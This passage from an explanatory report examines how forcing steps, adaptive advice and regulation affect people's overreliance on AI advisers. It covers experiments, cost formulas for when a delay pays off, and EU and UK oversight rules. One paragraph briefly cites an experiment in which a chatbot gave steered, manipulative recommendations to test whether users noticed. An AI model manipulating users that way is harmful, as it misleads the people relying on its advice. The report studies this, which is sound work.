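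A user who switches off the forcing step returns to the AI-first design and loses only the step's protection, while a user who gives up the AI also loses its correct advice. If forcing had driven one in ten people in the meal experiment to work without AI, where accuracy on the ingredient was 42%, the average would have fallen from 57% to 0.9 × 57 + 0.1 × 42 = 55.5%, slightly below the 56% of the plain designs. No experiment covered so far measured how many people give up an AI adviser because of a forcing step. Buçinca and colleagues raise this concern but have no data on it.

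### Do high stakes or experience change people's minds?

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. He said the common argument that professionals will put up with friction when mistakes are serious may be true in healthcare and law. These are informed opinions, and the article gives no measurements to support them.

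Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who dislikes approving every step and lets the agent run by itself for all of his own coding. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches back to checking each review. One customer in a company's promotional article is weak evidence, but his case illustrates how a person might accept friction for some work and refuse it for the rest.

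The two clinical studies can't settle the question, although both recruited professionals. The radiologists knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment, and the physicians worked on written cases. A proper test would have the same people use the same tool for routine and serious cases, and would record how often they skip the step or enter a placeholder in each type of case.

Researchers have measured how users' opinions change, but only over short periods. Among the radiologists, the two groups differed by less than ten percentage points in how often they found the AI useful for the first five images, and by as much as 30 for the last five. The dislike evidently did not fade within 40 images. We can't tell from the published gap whether the judge-first group came to find the AI less useful or the AI-first group came to find it more useful. The second would be a problem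 if the AI-first group had stopped checking the advice.

The share of physicians open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% before the session to 99% afterwards. But these figures combine physicians who answered first with those who used the AI first, and they concern AI in general, so they don't show that people get used to answering first.

The only longer-term data come from coding. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Avoiding the interruption was therefore becoming more common among people free to remove it, but new users were presumably joining throughout, so the growth can't show how any one person's patience changed.

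## Which users benefit, and can the design adapt to them?

Some people check advice without prompting, and others accept it whatever the screen looks like, so a forcing step that helps one user may only delay another. If designers could tell these users apart, they could show the slower screens only to the people who need them.

### Need for cognition in the meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues looked for such a difference in 2021. Earlier studies had found that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, get more out of demanding software. Participants in the meal experiment answered four questions about their need for cognition, and the researchers split them at the median score. The table gives the results for each half in percent.

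| | High, plain designs | High, forcing designs | Low, plain designs | Low, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right, AI wrong | 2 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Right ingredient found, AI wrong | 8 | 29 | 9 | 26 |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | 77 | 57 | 50 | 37 |
| Whole answer right, all meals | 44 | 43 | 25 | 21 |
| Right ingredient found, all meals | 66 | 68 | 45 | 44 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high half, a significant gain. In the low half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worry that forcing might create an "intervention-generated inequality". An intervention can help everyone and still widen the gap between groups if those already ahead gain the most. The high half was well ahead in this task, with 44% of its answers fully correct across all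 the AI designs, compared with 23% in the low half.

The data support this worry only in part. Both halves gained almost equally at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points, and both gains were significant. Only one half gained significantly on the whole answer, but that doesn't show that the halves differ. The published test statistics imply that each half's gain on the whole answer has a standard error of about three points, so the six-point difference between the gains is only about 1.4 times its own standard error, which chance could easily produce. Over all the meals, the gap in whole answers widened from 19 points to 22, but neither half's accuracy changed significantly.

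Even if the difference is real, it may reflect ability more than motivation. Choosing the replacement was the harder step, and people who are good at the task would choose better whether or not they enjoy thinking.

With the plain designs, the half of participants who enjoy thinking more agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient more often than the other half did (77% against 50%). The other half found the right ingredient about as rarely, but more often chose a third ingredient that was also wrong. This lowered their measured overreliance even though they were no better at catching the AI's error.

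When the AI was right, forcing may have reduced accuracy more in the half of users with a low need for cognition. By the arithmetic used earlier, the share of this half who found the ingredient fell from about 57% to 50%, compared with a fall from about 85% to 81% in the high half. These estimates come from rounded averages, so the difference is uncertain. Still, it is a reason for care with the researchers' suggestion that the low half might benefit from stricter forcing. They reasoned that this half would accept it because forcing had not lowered its ratings.

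Later tests of the same trait have given mixed results. In the psychiatric experiment, forcing failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people with a lower need for cognition tended to overrely more without timers, but the link could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The researchers point out that four questions measure the trait only roughly, and that a game-like puzzle may motivate even people who don't usually enjoy thinking.

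### Overreliance as a habit

A user's earlier behaviour predicted overreliance better than personality did. Swaroop and colleagues divided the participants in their second puzzle experiment into heavier and lighter overreliers, once by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and again by their behaviour in the last ten. The early grouping predicted the later one, both with and without timers. The test statistics imply that roughly 70% of participants stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Heavy overreliers also answered faster.

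The first experiment gave a similar result, except among participants who began with a five-minute block without timers. Their overreliance in that block did not predict their overreliance in the other three. This comparison included only 41 people, but it suggests that the habit can change when working conditions do. Both experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether someone who overrelies once will do so again on another day or with a different kind of task.

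None of the personality measures significantly predicted overreliance. Besides need for cognition, the researchers asked about the "Big Five" traits, such as neuroticism and agreeableness, and about how well people thought they performed under time pressure. Attitudes to AI may be slightly better predictors. In the chatbot experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations, but the correlation was 0.22, so trust accounted for only about 5% of the variation. People who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's manipulative messages but followed its recommendations about as often as everyone else.

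The habit of overrelying on AI matters for accuracy. In the second puzzle experiment, light overreliers scored higher than both the AI alone and people who worked without AI, while heavy overreliers did not beat both. This is partly true by definition, because following bad advice lowers the score. But when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first half of the session, light overreliers still beat both benchmarks in the second half in nearly every condition.

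### Specialists who feel challenged

Experience can create the opposite problem. In an experiment reported in *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, each working both AI-first and judge-first. Judging first led to useful reflection on cases of medium difficulty, but it could worsen performance on difficult ones. AI-first provoked less resistance but risked uncritical acceptance on the simpler cases.

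The proposed explanation is that contradictory advice threatens doctors' professional identity. A doctor who has just recorded a diagnosis may take the AI's disagreement as a challenge to their judgment. The effect was strongest in senior specialists, whose standing depends on making decisions independently. The identity explanation goes further than the commitment account, in which anyone who has recorded an answer tends to defend it.

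Resistance lowers accuracy most on difficult cases, because the doctor's first answer is more often wrong there. Suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time, and that a doctor who feels challenged accepts 25% of its helpful corrections instead of 75%. In the formula for judge-first accuracy, the loss on those corrections is 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − *h*), where *h* is the doctor's accuracy alone. The loss is four percentage points on easy cases if the doctor alone is right on 90% of them, and 20 points on hard cases if the doctor alone is right on 50%. The doctor would also reject some misleading corrections, which would offset part of the loss.

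The study had only 30 doctors, so its comparisons by seniority and difficulty rest on few people. A senior specialist who has been right in such disagreements before may also have good reason to keep a first answer. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues readily revised their answers after a chatbot set out the arguments for and against each diagnosis, so resistance to late advice may depend on how the software presents it as well as on who receives it. If the physiatrists' pattern holds, though, seniority and need for cognition call for different adjustments. A hospital might use judge-first for junior doctors, who tend to trust AI more according to Swaroop and colleagues, and be more cautious about using judge-first with senior doctors on the hardest cases.

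### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

An adaptive design makes such choices automatically. The software measures something about the user, the case or the AI, uses it to predict how well the user would do with each available form of help, and shows the form with the best prediction. The pause that *Adjust for Trust* gave to highly trusting users was a simple version. That experiment counted overreliance only when the user's first answer differed from the AI's, so it excluded mistakes that users had made independently.

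Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, sometimes withheld the advice altogether. They had found that in an earlier experiment, where people made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's, 66% of first predictions were already at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36% of cases the person's first prediction was more accurate, and in about a third of those cases seeing the advice made it worse.

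In their own experiment, 1,096 crowdworkers each estimated, on a scale from 0% to 100%, how likely 50 criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their release before trial. After each estimate, a program used the description of the defendant and the two estimates, the worker's and the algorithm's, to predict which was closer to the truth. The program was trained on 6,250 estimates that 250 other people had made about defendants whose outcomes were known. Workers saw the algorithm's estimate, and could revise their own, only when the program predicted that the algorithm's was closer.

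Each estimate scored 1 − *e*², where *e* is the gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none). An estimate of 30% for someone who violated the terms scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The last column shows how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it exactly.

| When workers saw the advice | Average score | Movement towards the advice |
|---|---|---|
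| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always (ordinary judge-first) | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The selective design scored about 0.78, significantly better than always showing the advice, but the gain was small and the algorithm alone scored 0.801. A worker who entered 30% for every defendant would also have scored about 0.78, because about a third of the defendants violated their terms. The design reduced one kind of mistake and increased another, and whether that is an improvement depends on which is worse. If estimates above 30% count as high-risk, workers wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, down from 38% with constant advice, but they missed 51% of those who violated their terms, up from 42%.

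Selective advice also helped keep workers' first answers independent. Workers who never saw the advice entered 0% for about a tenth of the defendants, and those estimates were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never predicted 0%, and workers who always saw its advice almost stopped entering it. Workers with selective advice continued to enter it. First answers in a judge-first design may therefore become less independent over time, as people learn to predict the AI's advice.

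### People rely more on advice they see less often

The last column of the table shows the scarcity effect, which Noti and Chen named. Suppose a worker first enters 20%, the algorithm gives 70%, and the worker revises to 60%. The worker has moved 40 of the 50 points, or 0.8 of the way to the algorithm's figure. People who saw advice only in some cases typically moved that far, while people who always saw it moved only about a third of the way.

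Better advice can't explain the whole difference, because people also moved 0.77 of the way toward the advice when the software chose at random which cases to show it on. Within that group, workers who happened to see advice less often followed it more. The correlation was modest (−0.29), and the experiment was not designed to find the cause. Noti and Chen suspect that people get used to constant advice and value rare advice more. People may also have taken the appearance of advice as a hint that their own answer was wrong.

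The scarcity effect disappeared under time pressure in the alien puzzles. Swaroop and colleagues also did not find it with judge-first, where people answer before seeing advice, although Noti and Chen found it among workers who also answered first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people who have spent almost a minute on a puzzle trust their own answer more than people who have spent ten seconds judging a defendant.

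For a designer, the danger is that people will follow the bad advice that still gets through. Suppose the software shows a share *s* of the misleading advice, and people accept what they see *k* times as often as before. They then follow less misleading advice in total only if

*s* × *k* < 1.

Noti and Chen's workers adopted the exact advice in 73.5% of cases with the selective design and 30.5% with constant advice, so *k*, the ratio of these rates, was about 2.4. If acceptance rises equally for good and bad advice, the software has to hide almost 60% of the misleading advice to keep people from following more of it than they would with constant advice. The program's published accuracy implies that it hid about 80% of the advice that would not have helped and about a third of the advice that would have. By this estimate, people still followed about half as much bad advice as they did with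 constant advice. A less accurate program could leave them worse off than one that showed everything.

### Choosing among several kinds of help

Noti and Chen's software could only show advice or withhold it. The software in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) could choose among four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with its explanation, and advice on demand. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. For example, someone who wanted to become more flexible needed the set with pilates rather than the one with running.

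The software tracked five things: whether the user was in the upper or lower half of the need-for-cognition scale, which factor decided the case (such as safety or the person's goal), whether the AI was right, how the user had done on earlier cases about that factor, and how the user had scored on three opening questions. One had four possible values and the others had two each, giving 4 × 2⁴ = 64 possible situations.

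To learn what worked, the researchers first gave 142 people randomly assigned help on 24 questions each. They then used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate *Q* of how well each kind of help turns out in each situation, and corrects it after every answer:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* + γ × *Q*′ − *Q*).

Here *r* is the reward, *Q*′ is the highest estimate for the next situation, α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count. When the goal was accuracy, *r* was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ was 0. *Q* was then roughly the share of right answers that a kind of help had produced in that situation, and the software picked the help with the highest *Q*. When the goal was to teach people the task, the reward came from a later test without AI, and γ was 0.99. The data were thin, with 3,408 answers for 256 combinations of situation and help, about 13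 each.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for accuracy did significantly better than always showing a recommendation with its explanation, in both halves of the need-for-cognition scale. In the first of these experiments, users in the high half were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% without help and 71% for the AI alone. The version trained for learning taught people more than the version trained for accuracy only in that first experiment, and only in the low half.

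The accuracy gains have a serious weakness, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. The software's input included whether the AI was right, so it tended to show advice when the AI was right and withhold it when the AI was wrong. Real software has to rely on the AI's confidence, which can be mistaken. If it did have information that the AI was wrong, it could simply correct the answer in a choice between two options. The result is best read as an upper limit on what this kind of adaptation can achieve, like the last row of Noti and Chen's table.

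Even so, users were less accurate than they could have been. If the software had shown every correct recommendation, and users had accepted them all and been right on 59% of the remaining cases, their accuracy would have been about 88%. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports that Buçinca and Gajos see reinforcement learning as a practical way to make human oversight of AI more effective, as laws such as the European Union's AI Act require. Whether it is practical will depend on how well the method works when the software has to estimate whether the AI is right.

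In the experiments, the kinds of help the software chose differed significantly between participants with higher and lower need for cognition when the goal was learning, but not when it was accuracy. Adapting to this trait may therefore matter more for teaching people than for preventing their errors.

People with a low need for cognition, however, rarely asked for advice that was available on demand. This difference matters for forcing designs because, for these people, advice on demand comes close to having no AI. It protects them from wrong advice but also deprives them of correct advice. An explanation without a recommendation caused more overreliance than the other kinds of help, although participants in the lower half for need for cognition learned more from a program that often used such explanations. People can evidently think about an explanation and learn from it, yet still follow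 it to the wrong answer.

### Adapting to a person's record

If overreliance is a habit, software could measure it directly instead of using a personality questionnaire. Swaroop and colleagues explored this with the participants who had received a random mix of designs under time pressure. On hard puzzles, heavy overreliers scored 70% with judge-first and 55% with AI-first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same with both but were faster with AI-first. Light overreliers generally did about as well with AI-first and finished sooner. This suggests using judge-first only for heavy overreliers on hard cases. But the researchers looked for the pattern after the experiment, and only about 23 of these participants were heavy overreliers.

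The benefit also depends on identifying heavy overreliers correctly. If early behaviour places about 70% of users in the correct half, about 30% of those labelled as heavy overreliers are mislabelled. If judging first adds 15 points on hard cases for heavy overreliers and nothing for the others, the labelled group gains an average of about 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 points on those cases. The mislabelled users lose time for no benefit.

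In a 2025 paper on personalising assistance, Swaroop and colleagues treat a person's tendency to overrely on AI as a hidden quality that the software has to infer before it can choose the right help. Inferring it is slow in ordinary work, because overreliance can be seen only when the AI is wrong and someone knows the right answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a user sees about three wrong recommendations in 60 cases.

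Three AI errors are also too few to label a user reliably. Suppose heavy overreliers follow 70% of wrong recommendations and light ones 30%, and the software labels each person by whether they accept or reject most of them. The label is right about 78% of the time after three errors and 87% after seven. An employer could collect this evidence faster by using practice cases with known answers and planted errors, though staff who recognise a test may be more careful than usual. The label may also go out of date, since people's strategies seem to change with the help they receive, and a heavy overrelier may no longer need judge-first after a month of using it.

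Software can instead keep learning while the person works. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that tries different kinds of support with each user, such as expert consensus or a language model's prediction, and shifts towards those that work best for that person. Experiments with people indicated that this can be useful in practice when users benefit from support. The method needs no questionnaire and can adapt when a user's habits change. However, it also has to try less suitable kinds of support with each user, and in a hospital those trials would involve real patients.

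## When is the added time worth its cost?

An organisation can add a forcing step to every decision or, as in the adaptive designs, only to some. Either way, it has to weigh the errors the step prevents against the time it takes and the correct advice it leads people to reject. This comparison fits in a short formula that extends the earlier threshold for giving a case more time.

### The break-even rule

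Let *p* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong. Let *G* be the accuracy users gain on those wrong recommendations when the design changes, and *L* the accuracy they lose on the right ones. In an average case the design adds *pG* to accuracy and subtracts (1 − *p*)*L*, so accuracy rises only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The break-even share of wrong advice is *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the AI errs less often than that, the design lowers overall accuracy even though it prevents some errors.

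The 2021 meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues illustrates the rule. With forcing, people found the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often when the AI was wrong, and about five points less often when it was right. Forcing therefore breaks even when the AI is wrong in 0.05/(0.19 + 0.05), or about 21%, of cases. The simulated AI was wrong on 25% of the meals, so forcing slightly improved overall accuracy.

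The 21% figure comes from one experiment with laypeople, and the five-point loss behind it is uncertain. If the true loss was two points, the break-even share would be about 10%, and if it was ten points, about 34%. The figure also differs between the two parts of the task. For the whole answer, including the replacement ingredient, forcing gained six points when the advice was wrong and lost about five when it was right, so the AI would have to be wrong about 45% of the time for forcing to break even.

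### Unequal costs and the price of time

The rule so far treats all mistakes as equally bad and time as free. To drop both assumptions, write *W* for the cost of a mistake when the AI was wrong, *R* for the cost of a mistake when it was right, and *T* for the price of the time the design adds to each case. The design is worth its cost if

*pGW* − (1 − *p*)*LR* > *T*, that is, if *p* > (*LR* + *T*)/(*GW* + *LR*).

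Suppose an employee costs $120 an hour and the step takes 30 seconds, so that *T* is $1. On the 2021 figures, with an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, forcing prevents a net of about one mistake per 100 cases. The extra time for those 100 cases costs $100. If all mistakes cost the same, the step is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than $100.

The result changes when a missed error is rare but very expensive. In an invented example, an AI advises a hospital pharmacist to approve or hold each prescription. Out of 1,000 prescriptions, it wrongly recommends approving ten that would harm the patient and is right about the other 990. A harmful prescription that gets through costs $20,000 on average, and a needless hold costs $100 in phone calls and delay. The hospital adds a 30-second step, and the pharmacist responds as people did in the 2021 experiment.

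| Effect of the step per 1,000 prescriptions | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prescriptions stopped | 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 | +$38,000 |
| Needless holds | 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 | −$4,950 |
| Time added | 8.3 hours | −$1,000 |
| Balance | | +$32,050 |

The pharmacist makes about 48 more mistakes than before, but the hospital is still far better off. With these costs, the step is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.16% of the AI's advice is wrong (6/3,805), or about one prescription in 630.

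The example assumes that the only correct recommendations the pharmacist rejects are recommendations to approve, but a more sceptical pharmacist may also release a harmful prescription that the AI correctly recommended holding. If just two of the roughly 50 rejections led to such releases, they would cost almost $40,000 and eliminate the gain. A hospital should therefore estimate the cost of each mistake from its effect on the patient, whether or not the AI was right. It could also require the added step only when the AI recommends approval, and let recommendations to hold take effect without it.

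Wages can understate the value of staff time. If the hospital hires nobody to cover the 8.3 hours, patients wait longer for their medicine or the pharmacist skips other checks. *T* should then be the value of the work the staff no longer do, which may be much higher than $1 per case.

### What changes as AI advisers improve

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to prevent, but a delay on every case takes as long as before. The table applies the 2021 figures to 1,000 cases with a 30-second step.

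| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors prevented | Correct answers lost | Added time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.5 | 37.5 | 11 minutes |
| 10% | 19 | 45 | 26 minutes |
| 5% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 1.9 | 49.5 | 4.4 hours |

In practice, *G* and *L* would probably change along with the AI. But if only 1% of the advice is wrong, the step lowers accuracy unless the loss on right advice falls from five percentage points to below 0.2.

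As AI improves, added time may also become less useful for catching wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable AI makes errors that are harder to detect because its output looks more convincing. They conclude that measuring overreliance becomes more important as AI improves. That seems right, but their argument also weakens the case for a simple delay, since a few more seconds may not expose a convincing error.

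For most work with an accurate AI, then, a delay on every case is hard to justify unless a missed error is very costly. A delay on selected cases can still be worthwhile if the organisation has a signal that picks out likely errors. Suppose the signal flags a share *d* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones. Among the flagged cases, the odds that the advice is wrong are *pd* to (1 − *p*)*f*. With equal costs and free time, a delay on those cases raises accuracy if

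*d*/*f* > (*L*/*G*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The signal has to be much better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones when the advice is more accurate. On the 2021 figures, *L*/*G* is about 0.26, so the signal has to be at least five times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a right one if 5% of the advice is wrong, and 26 times as likely if 1% is wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a signal flags 25 of them along with 75 of the 950 right ones. A delay on the 100 flagged cases prevents about 4.8 errors, loses about 3.8 correct answers and takes 50 minutes. A delay on all 1,000 prevents 9.5 errors but loses 47.5 correct answers and takes more than eight hours. The selective delay is better on balance, though it doesn't help with the 25 wrong recommendations that the signal missed.

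Swaroop and colleagues likewise want to slow people under time pressure only where the AI may be wrong. The AI's own confidence is the easiest signal of this to get, but it misses the AI's confident errors, as with time budgets.

### Testing a design before adopting it

The values of *G* and *L* depend on the staff, the cases and the AI, so an organisation has to measure its own. It can do this with a trial in which some staff use the current screen and others use the new one.

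The organisation should randomly assign staff to the slower or faster screen. If staff choose for themselves, the careful ones may pick the slower screen and make it look better than it is. Keeping each person on one screen is also safer than switching them from case to case, because habits formed with one design can carry over to the other. A third group without AI, if the organisation can afford one, would show whether the AI helps at all.

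The trial needs cases with known answers, such as scans for which a later biopsy settled the diagnosis. It also needs enough wrong advice, and an accurate AI produces little, so the organisers should replace some correct recommendations with wrong ones. Old cases are suitable because a mistake on them can't hurt anyone. In live work, somebody would have to stop every planted error before it took effect.

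According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidance suggests a similar check called "mystery shopping", in which assessors receive misleading outputs to see whether they notice.

Seeded errors should resemble the AI's real ones. When Rastogi and colleagues had people predict student performance with AI help, they caught planted errors more easily than the AI's own, so a trial with crude errors would overstate *G*. Seeding too many errors may also lead staff to distrust the AI and behave differently than they would in ordinary work.

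A standard approximation gives the number of answers the trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracy rates *x* and *y* at the usual 5% significance level, each group must give about

*n* = 7.84 × [*x*(1 − *x*) + *y*(1 − *y*)]/(*x* − *y*)²

answers. Detecting the rise from 8% to 27% on wrong advice takes about 59 answers per group. Detecting the fall from 72% to 67% on right advice takes more than 1,300. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because the formula treats all answers as independent and one person's answers tend to be alike.

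The trial can therefore detect the benefit of a forcing step with much less data than it needs to detect the harm. A small trial will tend to find a significant drop in overreliance and "no significant loss" on correct advice, even when the loss is large enough to cancel the gain. The organisers should check whether the design would still be worthwhile if *L* were at the upper end of its confidence interval.

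The software should log the first judgment if there is one, the advice, any revision, the final answer and the time of each step. The organisers can then calculate accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. They need both rates because the trial contains more AI errors than ordinary work does, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how accurate people would be in ordinary work. They can instead put *G* and *L* into the break-even rule with the AI's real error rate, and set the costs of mistakes before they see the results.

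A good result in the first week may not last, since staff can learn to click through a step or enter placeholder answers. The organisers should repeat the test after several weeks of use, with new cases so that nobody can answer from memory. If *G* has fallen from 0.19 to 0.10 and *L* is still 0.05, the break-even share has risen from 21% to 33%. Some staff should keep the old screen during those weeks so that the organisers can tell whether a change came from habit, an update to the AI or harder cases.

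### Measures that mislead

How often staff agree with an AI is not a reliable measure of how accurate their decisions are, but many organisations will be tempted to track it because they can do so without knowing the right answers. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 two-option cases, and two employees each accept 90 of its recommendations. One accepts all the right ones and rejects all the wrong ones, and so gets all 100 cases right. The other picks the 90 at random, and on average accepts 81 right recommendations and rejects one wrong one, and so gets 82 cases right.

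Instead, some of the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues review use the switch fraction, which is how often people change a first answer to match the advice. It is a better measure of influence, but organisations still have to calculate it separately for right and wrong advice. PPC Land reports that the Dutch draft treats how often assessors reject the algorithm's output as a starting point for monitoring. That is reasonable, since a rejection rate of zero over thousands of cases should at least prompt a closer look.

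Satisfaction ratings can't substitute for error rates, and time on screen is even less informative for these designs. A 30-second lock can add 30 seconds to every case whether or not people study the evidence. The added time is a drawback, and only error rates can show whether the organisation gained anything from it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company that provides such a system to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The law calls this tendency automation bias. The overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

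Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not say whether a person should judge a case before or after seeing the AI's output, and it sets no minimum time. It requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk. The provider can build them into the system, or the organisation using it can put them in place. They could include a screen that requires people to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, or a training course. The most specific rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border, migration and asylum work.

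Requiring awareness of bias is a weak safeguard, because medical students trained to recognise their own biases did not diagnose detectably better. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is part of that context, and an AI provider doesn't control how many cases a hospital gives each doctor.

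The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support arguably includes enough time, but the article doesn't mention it. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would help with a repeat test if the system records first judgments.

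None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment the National Law Review dates to 27 July 2026, postponed them. The delay covers the sections of the law that contain both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

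European data protection law already gives organisations another reason to care whether reviewers think, because it restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Human review takes a decision out of this category only if the review is meaningful, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) explains. If an employee approves everything unread, the decisions may therefore still count as solely automated.

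That consultation draft comes closer than the AI Act to addressing timing, with sections headed "Order of data", "Timing" and "Workload". In its announcement, in PrivacyWeb's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*, the regulator warns that time constraints on an employee can affect the outcome of a decision. One example in the draft illustrates how an algorithm can still sway someone who has judged first. An assessor interviews a job applicant and finds that they lack leadership, but begins to doubt this because an algorithm has scored the applicant's cover letter a 9. The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

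From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers could formally override it, but Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* says the EU's data protection supervisor found that they often could not intervene effectively. Excessive workloads were one reason, along with poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. A forcing step would have added to those workloads unless the service had also given each adviser fewer cases.

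British guidance may limit how far an organisation can concentrate its reviewers' time on selected cases. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance that requires someone to assess every decision about a person while it can still be changed. Spot checks are not enough, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. In recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the review must cover every candidate, not only those with high scores. An employer could still give doubtful applications more time than clear ones, but if it gave the clear ones no human attention, it would have to treat those decisions as automated.
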